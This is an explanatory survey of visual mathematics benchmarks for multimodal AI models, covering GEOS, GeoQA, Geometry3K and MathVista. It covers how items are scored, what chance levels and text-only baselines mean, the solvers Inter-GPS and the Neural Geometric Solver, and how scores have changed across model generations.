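# Visual mathematics benchmarks for multimodal models, from GeoQA and Geometry3K to MathVista, MMMU and MathVerse

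## What a visual mathematics benchmark contains and how it yields a score

A visual mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of mathematics questions with pictures, used to measure how well AI systems read and reason about diagrams, graphs and charts. Most systems tested today are multimodal models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Early benchmarks came before these models and contained only geometry problems, which researchers wrote special-purpose programs to solve. From 2023 on, new benchmarks mixed geometry with charts, function graphs, puzzles and college exam questions, because a single general model could attempt all of them.

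A benchmark score is nearly always the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. How informative that score is depends on the questions, which of them the model had to answer, and how many it could have got right by guessing or ignoring the pictures.

### One item and three ways to get it wrong

Researchers call each problem in a benchmark an item. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, say that an item consists of inputs (here a picture and some text), a question, and a reference answer, the correct answer against which they check the model's reply. Many items also list options, one of which is right. Items without options are free-form questions, which the model must answer with a number or a short text.

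*Inter-GPS* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) introduced Geometry3K, a set of 3,002 high-school problems, together with a geometry solver of the same name as the paper. One problem reads, in full, "Find y. Round to the nearest tenth." The options are 18.8, 23.2, 25.9 and 44.0, and the reference answer is C, 25.9. The rest of the information is in the picture, which shows a triangle ABC where side AB measures 32, the angle at C measures 54 degrees, and AB and BC are marked as equal. A line of length y runs from B to a point D on AC, meeting it at a right angle.

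To solve the item, a student first notes that BC must also be 32. The small triangle BCD has its right angle at D, so BC is its longest side, and y is opposite the 54-degree angle. The sine of an angle in a right triangle is the opposite side divided by the longest side, so y = 32 × sin 54° = 32 × 0.809 = 25.9.

Suppose a model answers A, 18.8. This is 32 × cos 54°, the length of segment AD, which the Geometry3K annotators label x. A model would answer A if it took the wrong segment for y, or if it read the picture correctly but confused sine with cosine. Answer D, 44.0, is equally ambiguous. It is 32 × tan 54°, which a model would get by assigning the 32 to the short side CD, or by reading the triangle correctly and using the wrong ratio. A third model might read the picture correctly and choose the sine, but miscalculate the product as 23.9, which is closest to option B. Misreading the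 picture, not knowing the theorem and miscalculating are different weaknesses, but each of these answers scores zero.

Someone has to read a model's replies to tell different kinds of error apart. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) examined 150 wrong answers to its college-level questions by GPT-4V, the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to accept images. It attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) sorted the errors of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and attributed 41.5% to flawed reasoning from a correctly read picture, 22.8% to misperception, 17.9% to gaps in knowledge, 7.5% to miscalculation and the rest to misunderstandings. The two tallies do not show that models' main weakness has shifted from perception to reasoning, because the questions and categories differ, and *MMGist* had already removed the easiest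 items, those on which a panel of 12 models averaged more than 90% correct.

A model can also give a correct answer with a wrong explanation. For *MathVista*, Lu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked human workers to check 250 replies by Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The answer was right but the explanation entirely wrong in 8.1% of the replies, and partly wrong in a further 6.8%. Roughly one reply in seven therefore earned a point despite a flawed explanation.

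### Training, validation and test questions

Benchmark makers split their questions into three parts so that solvers can learn from some and be tested fairly on others. Developers adjust a solver on the training part, compare versions of it on the validation part, and report its score on the test part. Geometry3K has 2,101 training, 300 validation and 601 test items. GeoQA (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021), a set of Chinese middle-school exam problems, has 3,499, 745 and 754, in the same order. Both sets also include annotations, such as GeoQA's step-by-step solution programs, from which a solver can learn more than the final answer.

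If the triangle item and its answer had also been in the training part, a solver could reply "25.9" without any trigonometry. The presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data is called contamination. General models made this problem worse because their developers train them on enormous quantities of public text, which may well include the benchmark.

General models are also already trained, so the newer benchmarks have little need for a training set. Lu and colleagues published 1,000 MathVista items with answers, as a subset called testmini for quick evaluation, and withheld the answers to the other 5,141. MMMU has 150 development items, which can serve as worked examples in a prompt, 900 validation items and 10,500 test items.

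### From replies to a percentage

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of items. Geometry3K has 601 test items, so each counts for about 0.17 percentage points, and the 57.5% that Lu and colleagues report for Inter-GPS corresponds to about 346 correct answers.

Whether an answer counts as correct can depend on the question format. Inter-GPS computes a length and chooses the nearest option. If it rounded sin 54° to 0.8, it would get 25.6, choose 25.9 and be marked correct. The same 25.6 would be wrong in a free-form version of the question. Multiple-choice options allow for small errors, and they also help a solver detect large ones, since a result of 90 would not be close to any option.

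General models are harder to score because they reply in prose, usually writing out their reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. On the triangle item, a model might note the equal sides, set up the sine, work out the product and finish with "so the answer is C". The final answer has to be separated from the surrounding text before it can be compared with the reference answer, a step known as answer extraction. For MathVista, Lu and colleagues used GPT-4 for this step, and it extracted the answer correctly in more than 99.5% of 200 trial replies. A model that extracts or grades another model's answers is called a judge model. In Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), *MathVerse*, the judge also marks the individual reasoning steps, so a model can earn partial credit for sound reasoning with a wrong final answer.

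A benchmark score should be read against the chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing. The chance level is 25% for questions with four options, 20% for those with five, and close to zero for free-form questions. MathVista mixes multiple-choice and free-form questions and has a chance level of 17.9%. A score of 30% is therefore weak on Geometry3K, where questions have four options, and somewhat better on MathVista.

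The other point of comparison is the text-only baseline, the score a model gets when researchers withhold the picture. The example item can't be answered without its triangle, because "Find y" alone doesn't specify what y is. Lu and colleagues confirmed that Geometry3K as a whole also depends on its diagrams. Inter-GPS scored 57.5% with them and 25.4%, which is chance, without them. A low baseline is informative only if the same system does well once it has the picture. The simplest neural network in their comparison scored 25.3% from the text alone and 26.7% from text and diagram together. It was guessing both times, so its low baseline doesn't show whether the questions require the diagrams.

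### GEOS and the question of the picture

The field began with a set of 186 geometry questions that Seo, Hajishirzi and colleagues assembled at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI for *Solving Geometry Problems* (2015). Most come from the SAT, the American college admission test, and its official practice exams. Each question has a text, a diagram and five answer options. The set is split into 67 training questions, 64 practice questions and 55 official ones. Both the set and the program that Seo and colleagues wrote to solve it are called GEOS.

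The program turned each sentence into candidate statements in a formal language, such as that the radius of circle O equals 5, and scored how well each statement matched the wording. It then compared the statements with the lines and circles it had found in the diagram, kept the most plausible set, and checked whether each of the five options was consistent with that set. It answered only when exactly one option passed. Seo and colleagues supplied transcriptions of the letters and numbers in the diagrams, so the program did not have to read them.

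GEOS answered 27 of the 55 official SAT questions correctly, got 1 wrong and left 27 blank. The SAT at the time deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, so GEOS scored 26.75 points out of 55, or 49%. Guessing blindly gains nothing on average under this rule, because one guess in five earns a point and the other four lose a quarter of a point each. If GEOS had guessed on the 27 blanks and wrong answers had carried no penalty, its expected score would have been about 59%, ten points higher. Lu and colleagues later compared the 49% with a score of 67% for Inter-GPS on the same 55 questions. On Geometry3K, Inter-GPS picks an option at random whenever it finds no solution. If it did so here too, part of its 18-point lead comes from lucky guesses.

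More importantly, Lu and colleagues count 80.5% of the GEOS problems, about 150 of the 186, as solvable without the diagram, compared with less than 1% for Geometry3K. They do not describe how they counted, which must have involved judgement. For example, one question that Seo and colleagues print describes a circle with centre O and radius 5, a diameter AC perpendicular to a chord BD, and a length CE of 2, and asks for the length of BD. The text never says where E is, and Seo and colleagues cite this as a fact that only the diagram provides. Yet a reader without the diagram would surely guess that E is the point where the two lines cross, and the answer, 8, then follows by Pythagoras.

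When Seo and colleagues switched off the diagram part of their program, its score on the official questions fell from 49% to 5%. The drop came mostly from losing the diagrams' help in interpreting the English, which a competent reader may not need. In one worked example, the text component gave a score of 0.74 to a false reading, that two lines were parallel, and the diagram component lowered the score to 0.02. The 80.5% figure, which describes the questions rather than the 2015 program, matters more for today's models because they read English very well.

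So a high score on such a set may come from reading the text alone. The score can still be useful, because solving a problem from its description takes real geometry. Chen and colleagues had ten top-scoring students attempt GeoQA problems from the text alone, drawing their own diagrams. The students got 63.0% right, compared with 92.3% when they saw the real diagrams. But solving problems this way doesn't require the ability to read a diagram, which is what sets a visual benchmark apart from an ordinary one. Much of the later work on these benchmarks tries to determine whether the score depends on the picture.

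The question still matters in 2026, as it did for GEOS. Yuan and colleagues audited 23,250 items from 18 widely used benchmarks, including MathVista and MMMU. They gave five models only the text of each item, without the image, eight times each. On MMMU the models averaged 51.2%, about twice the chance level. They then discarded every item that the models got right more than half the time (more than 80% for yes-or-no questions), which removed 40.7% of the pool.

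Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, measured the effect as the ratio of accuracy without the images to accuracy with them. Four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks. Half of those benchmarks are medical and none is purely mathematical, so the figure does not apply directly to geometry. Guessing also raises the ratio. On a four-option test, a model that scores 80% with the pictures and guesses blindly without them still keeps 31% of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues also found that models did markedly worse when the prompt told them that the image was missing and asked them to guess, so a text-only baseline depends partly on the prompt's wording.

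### The main sets

The table gives the counts from the papers that introduced each set. Two more collections, MATH-Vision (2024) and MV-MATH (2025), matter later. *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,040 problems for MATH-Vision and 2,009 for MV-MATH, whose problems each involve several images.

| Set | Year | Size | Source of questions | Answer format |
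|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEOS | 2015 | 186 | SAT and practice exams, plus an earlier high-school set | Five options |
| GeoQA | 2021 | 4,998 | Chinese middle-school exams | Four options |
| Geometry3K | 2021 | 3,002 | Two high-school textbooks | Four options |
| MathVista | 2023 | 6,141 | 28 existing datasets and 3 new ones | 55% options, 45% free-form |
| MMMU | 2023 | 11,550 | College exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects | 94% options, 6% free-form |
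| MathVerse | 2024 | 2,612 problems in six versions each | GeoQA, GEOS and Geometry3K (53%), public question banks (47%) | 62% options, 38% free-form |

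## Geometry problems with annotated solutions: GeoQA and Geometry3K

Solvers could answer many GEOS questions from the text alone, and its 67 training questions were far too few to train a neural network. In 2021 two groups released much larger collections, GeoQA and Geometry3K, which annotate every problem with more than the correct option. GeoQA gives the calculation that leads to the answer, written as a short program. Geometry3K gives the facts in the text and the diagram, written in a formal language. Both kinds of annotation help researchers find out why a solver failed, but they show different parts of its work.

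### GeoQA: the calculation as a program

Chen and colleagues collected the 4,998 GeoQA problems from two Chinese education websites. Of these, 2,737 ask for an angle, 1,869 for a length and 392 for something else, such as an area. The diagrams are small, averaging 108 by 140 pixels. A group of more than ten trained college students wrote one program per problem, based on the explanation that came with it, and a member of Chen's team checked every program.

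A GeoQA program is a sequence of operations drawn from a set of 18, each taking one to three values. Three operations are basic (Equal, Double, Half), four are arithmetic and five are trigonometric. The other six stand for theorems and formulas: two forms of the Pythagorean theorem, proportion, the area and perimeter of a circle, and the area of a cone. A value can be a number from the problem, the result of an earlier step, or one of seven constants, which are 30, 60, 90, 180, 360, π and 0.618 (from the golden ratio).

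Suppose a problem gives a circle of radius 5 and a chord of length 6, and asks how far the chord is from the centre. The options are 3, 4, 5 and 8. A line from the centre that meets the chord at a right angle also cuts it in half. This makes a right-angled triangle whose longest side is the radius and whose shorter sides are half the chord and the distance. The program has two steps:

1. Half(6) = 3
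2. PythagoreanMinus(5, 3) = √(5² − 3²) = 4

The program records the arithmetic but not the geometry that justifies it. For example, Half(80) = 40 is the program both for an angle at a circle's circumference that stands on an 80-degree arc and for each half of a bisected 80-degree angle. A solver can therefore produce the right program for the wrong reason.

Chen and colleagues allowed at most four operations per program and dropped the few problems that needed more. The average program has just under two operations. Because the dropped problems were the hard ones, GeoQA is somewhat easier than the exams it came from.

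### How the 2021 solvers did on GeoQA

Chen and colleagues also built the Neural Geometric Solver, which learns to write these programs. The network encodes the text and the diagram separately, combines them, and writes several candidate programs, ranked by likelihood. The solver runs the candidates in that order and takes the first one whose result matches one of the four options. On the chord problem, a candidate that skipped the halving might compute √(6² − 5²) = 3.3, which matches none of the options, so the solver would try the next candidate. A candidate that stopped after Half(6) would give 3, which is one of the options, so the solver would wrongly choose it.

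The answer options contribute a good deal to the solver's score. With one candidate per problem, the solver got 46.3% of the test questions right and gave no answer to 41.2%. With ten candidates it got 60.0% right, which is the main result, and with a hundred it got 63.9%. But its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 79% with one candidate to 69% with ten and 66% with a hundred.

The programs were valuable for training. Three networks that chose among the options without writing a program scored between 32.8% and 39.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

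How much the diagrams help is less clear. One solver used the pretrained language model BERT to read only the text and wrote programs from it. It scored 54.4%. When Chen and colleagues also gave it the diagram, its score fell to 52.5%. That drop of 14 questions out of 754 could be chance, but the diagram didn't help. Their own solver got about 42 more questions right than the text-only one, but not all of that lead comes from the diagrams, because the solver was also trained on labels naming the topics each problem involves.

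The ten top students scored 63.0% without the diagrams and 92.3% with them. They tried each question first without its diagram and then with it, all within a single two-minute limit, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

On angle questions, the text-only solver beat the students who worked from the text, by 65.7% to 58.0%. On length questions it was far behind, at 41.0% against 71.7%. It probably did well on angles because exam questions about them follow a few patterns. A network trained on 1,932 of these questions can learn, without seeing a diagram, that the answer is usually half of the given angle, or the given angle subtracted from 90 or 180. The answer options also eliminate some of its mistakes.

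### Geometry3K: the facts as formal statements

Lu and colleagues annotated each problem rather than its solution. Their formal language has 91 predicates, or names for shapes, relations and quantities, such as Line, Perpendicular and LengthOf. A predicate applied to particular points or numbers makes a literal, a single statement of fact. The "Find y" triangle from the previous section has eight literals.

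| Source | Literal | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Find(y) | The question asks for y |
| Diagram | Equals(LengthOf(Line(A,B)), 32) | AB is 32 long |
| Diagram | Equals(LengthOf(Line(B,D)), y) | BD has length y |
| Diagram | Equals(MeasureOf(Angle(A,C,B)), 54) | The angle at C is 54 degrees |
| Diagram | Equals(LengthOf(Line(A,D)), x) | AD has length x |
| Diagram | PointLiesOnLine(D, Line(A,C)) | D is on AC |
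| Diagram | Perpendicular(Line(B,D), Line(C,D)) | BD and CD meet at a right angle |
| Diagram | Equals(LengthOf(Line(A,B)), LengthOf(Line(B,C))) | AB and BC are equally long |

Seven of the eight come from the diagram. Across the dataset, the annotators wrote 6,293 literals for the texts and 27,213 for the diagrams, so about four in five literals come from the diagrams.

Geometry3K has no counterpart to GeoQA's programs. Lu and colleagues considered it too laborious to have people write down which theorems solve each problem.

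### How Inter-GPS solves a problem

Inter-GPS, the solver that Lu and colleagues built, tries to produce the literals itself and then reasons from them. It works in four steps.

1. **Parse the text.** Handwritten rules match patterns of words and turn them into literals. "Find y" becomes Find(y). The rules were 97% accurate, against 67% for a neural network that Lu and colleagues tried in their place.

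2. **Parse the diagram.** A standard image-processing method finds the points, lines, arcs and circles. A trained detector then finds the symbols and labels, and character-recognition software reads the labels. Next, Inter-GPS has to work out what each symbol belongs to. It assigns symbols to nearby lines, points or arcs, subject to geometric constraints. For example, it can attach a right-angle mark only to two lines that do meet at a right angle. In the triangle, the solver must attach the label 32 to AB and the label y to BD. If it swaps them, every later step will be wrong.

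3. **Apply theorems.** Inter-GPS has 17 theorems, each in the form of a rule: if certain facts hold, add a new one. In the triangle, D lies on AC, so the angle at C in the small triangle BCD is also 54 degrees. The law of sines then gives y / sin 54° = BC / sin 90°.

4. **Solve the equations.** BC equals AB, which is 32, so y = 32 × sin 54° = 25.9. Inter-GPS picks the option closest to its result, which is C.

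The order in which a solver tries theorems affects its speed, so Lu and colleagues trained a network to suggest an order. They had no annotated solutions to learn from, so they made the solver try up to 100 random theorem sequences on each training problem and kept the shortest one that worked, which gave them 1,501 examples. With correct literals as input, the solver needed 13.2 steps on average when it tried theorems in random order, and 7.1 with the final method, which starts with the network's suggestions and then tries simple theorems before complicated ones. Accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 78.3%, so the search for theorems was evidently not what limited Inter-GPS's accuracy.

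### Where Inter-GPS went wrong

Inter-GPS scored 57.5% when it parsed the problems itself and 78.3% when Lu and colleagues gave it the annotators' literals. Both scores include some correct guesses. Lu and colleagues replaced the text literals and the diagram literals separately to find the source of the 21-point gap.

| | No diagram literals | Diagram parsed by Inter-GPS | Diagram annotated by people |
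|---|---|---|---|
| **No text literals** | 25.0% | 46.6% | 58.7% |
| **Text parsed by Inter-GPS** | 25.4% | 57.5% | 75.0% |
| **Text annotated by people** | 25.4% | 58.0% | 78.3% |

Correct text literals raise the 57.5% score by 0.5 points, and correct diagram literals raise it by 17.5 points, so the weak point was reading the diagram.

Even with correct formal input, Inter-GPS missed 21.7% of the questions. Some of these need theorems outside its 17, and it did poorly on combined shapes and shaded regions. On the same input, it got 83.1% of the angle questions right but only 62.3% of the area questions. A larger library of theorems removes most of the errors. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Structural Priors for Geometry Theorem Prediction*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 choose theorems from a library of about 300 for a symbolic solver to apply. Also given correct formal input,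 their system solved 95.2% of a slightly reduced Geometry3K test set.

Annotations can contain mistakes, which limit the results that experiments like these can achieve. In *Euclid-Omni*, Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) corrected several such mistakes in Geometry3K before testing their symbolic solver on it.

Lu and colleagues ran the same kind of replacement on a simple neural network that takes in both the text and the diagram. It had scored 26.7%, barely above chance, and reached 35.9% when annotated literals replaced both inputs. So misreading the diagram was only part of its problem. The network still got most questions wrong when it had all the facts, and nobody could have told this from its final score.

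### What the annotations measure

With the right annotations, a researcher can distinguish the three errors the previous section described for the triangle item: misreading the picture, choosing the wrong ratio, and miscalculating. Suppose a model answers 18.8, which is 32 × cos 54°. If its literals give y as the length of AD, it misread the diagram. If its literals are correct but its program has a cosine where the annotated program has a sine, it chose the wrong ratio. If both are correct but the result is wrong, the error is in the arithmetic.

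This diagnosis requires the facts and the steps, and neither of the 2021 datasets has both. A researcher who had only GeoQA's programs would see the cosine but couldn't tell whether it came from a misread diagram. Geometry3K's literals would let the researcher rule out a misreading, but there would be no reference for the steps.

The two datasets also differ in how much their problems depend on diagrams. Lu and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of Geometry3K problems can be solved without the diagram. GeoQA's text seems to give much of the information needed, since the students scored 63.0% and the solver 54.4% from the text alone.

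Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *GeoReform*. They added formal facts to the input of Qwen3-VL, a family of multimodal models from Alibaba, and measured the change in accuracy at four model sizes, with answer options provided. On PGPS9K, an extension of Geometry3K, the facts raised accuracy at every size, by 5.5 to 21.5 points. On GeoQA, they raised it by 7.5 and 3.0 points for the two smaller models and lowered it by 1.0 and 2.0 points for the two larger ones. This pattern would be expected if GeoQA's text already contains most of the facts. It isn't conclusive, because the PGPS9K facts came from the dataset's own annotations, while the GeoQA facts came from OpenAI's GPT-5, which may have made mistakes.

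The same experiments show a limit of the replacement method. On 200 Geometry3K problems, adding facts corrected 28 of the wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model but made 13 right answers wrong. Wang and colleagues traced some of these failures to irrelevant angle relations that led the model away from a simple solution. The change in score therefore combines the benefit of not having to read facts from the picture with the difficulty of sorting through them.

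### Right answers with wrong steps

Annotated steps can also reveal when a solver reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, but researchers rarely use them for this. GeoQA itself scores only the final answer, because a problem can have several valid programs and the annotation contains only one. General multimodal models write prose, which cannot be compared directly with a program or a list of literals, so people have to read the replies.

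Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BiNSGPS*, did this for 100 Geometry3K questions. They found at least one invalid step in about 22% of the successful solutions by Qwen3-VL-Plus, a larger Alibaba model, and in 30% of those by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also had three general models list the facts in 100 randomly chosen Geometry3K problems and checked the lists for accuracy and completeness. None of the models scored above 60%.

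Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GeoFocus*, checked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model's replies to 200 problems from Geometry3K, GeoQA and a later set called FormalGeo7K for misread diagrams. They found misreadings in 118 replies, including some where the final answer was right. At the accuracy they report for this model on the three sets, it would have answered about 113 of the 200 problems correctly. These two counts total 231, so if the sample was typical, the model got at least 30 problems right after misreading the diagram. Some of the misread details may not have mattered, and in GeoQA the text may have supplied the correct ones.

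After training in perception, the same model misread 80 of the 200 diagrams. Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that the training improved more than the final score. They could get such evidence only by checking the intermediate steps.

### Later sets for geometry alone

Later collections extended these two datasets. GeoQA+ (2022) enlarged GeoQA with further annotated problems, and UniGeo (2022) added proofs. A proof has no numerical answer to check against a reference or a list of options, so its steps are graded instead.

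PGPS9K (2023) extends Geometry3K to 9,022 problems. According to *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (2026), these problems share 4,000 different diagrams. PGPS9K has both detailed diagram annotations and solution programs, which Geometry3K and GeoQA offered separately. Because PGPS9K builds on Geometry3K, good scores on both are weaker evidence than good scores on two unrelated datasets.

FormalGeo7K (2023) has the most detailed annotations. Each problem comes with its text and diagram, a formal description of both, and the sequence of theorems that solves it, so researchers can group problems into levels by the number of theorems in their solutions. Zhao and colleagues report results for GPT-5.2 on six such levels.

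| Theorems needed | Problems | GPT-5.2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 479 | 80.4% |
| 3–4 | 376 | 73.4% |
| 5–6 | 266 | 74.8% |
| 7–8 | 157 | 63.1% |
| 9–10 | 62 | 59.7% |
| 11 or more | 60 | 46.7% |

GPT-5.2, working without a symbolic solver, got 73.1% overall. Its accuracy declined on the harder levels because they require longer reasoning. Harder pictures can't explain the decline, because Zhao and colleagues gave every system the correct formal description of the problem. On the same test, Inter-GPS fell much more steeply, from 76.2% on the easiest level to 15.0% on the hardest. An average over all six levels hides most of these declines, since 61% of the problems need four theorems or fewer.

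*Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reading and reasoning together by giving models the FormalGeo7K statements with the original diagrams. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 85.4%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 85.3% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.6%. These scores aren't good evidence that models do better with pictures than with formal descriptions, because GPT-5.4 is a newer model than GPT-5.2. The test sets also differ. Xu and colleagues used 1,396 problems and Zhao and colleagues 1,400, while Deng and colleagues describe a FormalGeo7K test set of 1,050.

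### General models on GeoQA and Geometry3K

The solvers of 2021 were trained on geometry and could solve only geometry problems. In 2025 and 2026, researchers more often used the two test sets to measure general models, whose scores had started low. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Test-Time Scaling for Plane Geometry Problem Solving*, list GPT-4V at 34.8% on Geometry3K and 43.4% on GeoQA. Inter-GPS and the Neural Geometric Solver had both scored higher two years before GPT-4V appeared.

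Later scores are much higher, but they depend on whether the model saw the answer options. The table keeps the two formats apart.

| Model | Tested by | Geometry3K, with options | Geometry3K, without options | GeoQA, with options | GeoQA, without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues, *BiNSGPS* | 57.1% | 46.3% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | Deng and colleagues | – | 34.6% | – | 34.0% |
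| Qwen3-VL-8B | Wang and colleagues, *GeoReform* | 69.0% | 54.0% | 81.0% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Deng and colleagues | – | 55.4% | – | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Wang and colleagues, *GeoReform* | 76.5% | 70.0% | 92.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | Wang and colleagues, *BiNSGPS* | 84.5% | 77.9% | – | – |

Answer options raised these models' Geometry3K scores by 6.5 to 15 points. When the format is the same, the two measurements of Qwen3-VL-8B agree closely, at 54.0% and 55.4%. The two measurements of GPT-4o, both without options, differ by almost 12 points on the same set. The gap must come from the prompt, the model version, or how each group extracted and checked the answers.

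Deng and colleagues also list scores for OpenAI's o3 (81.0% on Geometry3K and 79.3% on GeoQA) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (80.7% on Geometry3K and 79.6% on GeoQA). They copied these scores from an earlier paper, which may have used a different format from their own tests.

If GeoQA's text reveals much of the problem, general models should score higher on it than on Geometry3K, and many do. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 15.5 points higher on GeoQA with options, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 11 points higher in Deng and colleagues' tests. But o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about the same on both sets, as did GPT-4o, though its scores were much lower. The sets also differ in their sources and problem types, so the gap is at best a rough sign of how much the text helps.

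Qwen3-VL-32B's 92.0% on GeoQA is about the same as the top students' 92.3% from 2021. The model's score and the other accuracies reported with it are all multiples of half a percentage point, which fits a sample of 200 questions rather than the full test set of 754. The model's true score could therefore easily be a few points higher or lower.

Without any symbolic solver, GPT-5.2 has also overtaken the networks built specially for geometry. The best of these in Wang and colleagues' *BiNSGPS* comparison, LANS (2024), scored 82.3% on Geometry3K with answer options and 72.1% without. BiNSGPS itself, a hybrid in which a general model and a symbolic solver correct each other, scored highest, at 95.2% with options and 90.5% without. Like the Neural Geometric Solver of 2021, it goes back over its work if its result matches none of the options.

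BiNSGPS also uses a specialised network to read the diagram, and this network recognises basic elements and their positions with more than 99% accuracy. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-5.2 falls short because general image encoders lose fine spatial detail, but they did not test this on GPT-5.2. The direct test is to supply correct diagram facts and see how many errors disappear, as Lu and colleagues did with Inter-GPS. The *GeoReform* experiments gave Qwen3-VL-32B these facts in writing on PGPS9K, and its accuracy rose from 76.5% to 87.0%, so its errors fell by a little under half.

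## A broad test compiled from existing datasets: MathVista

GeoQA and Geometry3K contain only geometry, so a good score on either is weak evidence that a model can read a bar chart, a price list or the graph of a function. MathVista, released in 2023, tests all of these skills along with geometry. Lu, who had also led the work on Geometry3K, compiled it with colleagues, taking most of its 6,141 items from existing datasets. The overall score averages results on very different skills, so its meaning depends on the mix of items.

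### How Lu and colleagues assembled the items

MathVista draws on 28 existing datasets and three new ones. Lu and colleagues took at most 400 items from each source, so that no large dataset would dominate.

Nine of the 28 existing sets were made for mathematics or quantitative science, and they supplied 2,666 items. GEOS, Geometry3K, GeoQA+ and UniGeo contain geometry problems. CLEVR-Math, IconQA and TabMWP contain simple arithmetic problems about computer-generated scenes, drawings and tables, respectively. SciBench and TheoremQA contain college-level science and mathematics problems.

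The other 19 are general picture-question datasets, covering charts, scanned documents, school science diagrams, photographs and medical images. Lu and colleagues reviewed more than 70 such datasets, kept those that were public and contained some mathematics, and then selected items in two steps.

1. **Keyword filter.** A program kept questions that had a number as their answer or contained a word from a list that included "most", "total", "average" and "gap". This left 4,949 candidates.
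2. **Human check.** Three annotators judged whether each candidate needed mathematical reasoning, and the majority decided. A question qualified if it involved numbers or symbols and required some operation on them, or if it called for logic or pattern-finding. Counting, reading off a number or recalling a date was not enough.

After this check and the 400-item limit, 2,739 items remained. The annotators' Fleiss' kappa was 0.775, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They mostly agreed on what counts as mathematics, but a fair number of items were borderline.

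Lu and colleagues created three new datasets to fill gaps they saw in the old ones. IQTest has 228 intelligence-test puzzles, FunctionQA has 400 questions about function graphs, and PaperQA has 107 questions about figures and tables in research papers from August 2023. These add up to 735, but Lu and colleagues give a total of 736.

### Five tasks, seven kinds of reasoning

Each item belongs to one of five tasks:

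- **Figure question answering** covers charts, plots, maps and documents, and also the IQTest puzzles.
- **Geometry problem solving** covers the four geometry sources.
- **Math word problems** are everyday arithmetic questions where the picture supplies the numbers or objects.
- **Textbook question answering** covers science questions with diagrams, and the function graphs of FunctionQA.
- **Visual question answering** covers general questions, mostly about photographs.

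Lu and colleagues also label each item with the kinds of reasoning it needs. An item can have several labels (1.45 on average), so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Reasoning type | Share of items | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 34.1% | Basic operations and properties of numbers |
| Statistical | 30.5% | Reading data, averages, trends, probability |
| Algebraic | 28.5% | Variables, equations, functions and their graphs |
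| Geometry | 23.3% | Shapes, sizes and spatial relations |
| Numeric common sense | 14.0% | Everyday quantities, times and estimates |
| Scientific | 10.7% | Formulas, rates and proportions in science |
| Logical | 3.8% | Patterns, sequences and deduction |

Two items show how much the required skills differ. The first gives a right triangle ABC with the right angle at C, AC = 8 and AB = 10, and asks for the sine of angle B. AC is opposite B and AB is the hypotenuse, so the answer is 8/10, or 4/5. The question text contains all of this information, so a model can ignore the picture. Google's Bard set up the fraction correctly, then wrote that 8/10 equals 3/5 and chose the wrong option.

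The other item shows a photograph and asks, "What is the age gap between these two people in image?" The reference answer is 7. The question contains no numbers, so a model must recognise the people and know when they were born, or guess their ages exactly from their faces, and then subtract. The question passes the keyword filter because "gap" is on the list and the answer is a number. Bard replied that it could not help with images of people. This item tests recognition and memory with almost no mathematics, but it counts for one point, the same as the triangle item, which tests trigonometry and does not require vision.

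### The results of 2023

Lu and colleagues tested 12 models on testmini, the public subset of 1,000 items. GPT-4V scored 49.9% and Bard 34.8%. GPT-4, which received only the question text and two worked examples, scored 29.2%. The seven open-source multimodal models received the images but scored lower, between 19.8% and 26.1%. Always giving the most common answer for each question format would have scored 26.3%, more than any of the seven.

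The published results give percentages for each task but not the number of items. The counts in the table fit those percentages and reproduce the overall scores exactly.

| Task | Items | Random guessing | GPT-4, no picture | Bard | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure question answering | 269 | 18.2% | 20.1% | 26.0% | 43.1% |
| Geometry problem solving | 208 | 21.6% | 44.7% | 47.1% | 50.5% |
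| Math word problems | 186 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 29.6% | 57.5% |
| Textbook question answering | 158 | 19.6% | 46.2% | 48.7% | 65.2% |
| Visual question answering | 179 | 26.3% | 31.3% | 26.8% | 38.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 17.9% | 29.2% | 34.8% | 49.9% |

### What the average hides

GPT-4V answered 207 more items correctly than GPT-4 did without the pictures. Of these, 91 were word problems and 62 were figure questions. Word problems depend heavily on the picture. For example, one asks how much Luca needs to buy a sour apple candy and a butterscotch candy, but the prices appear only in a table in the image.

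GPT-4 got 93 of the 208 geometry items right without seeing the diagrams, and GPT-4V got 105 right with them. Geometry therefore accounted for only 12 of the 207 additional items that GPT-4V got right overall. This fits the earlier evidence that many problems in GEOS and GeoQA, which GeoQA+ extends, can be solved from the text alone.

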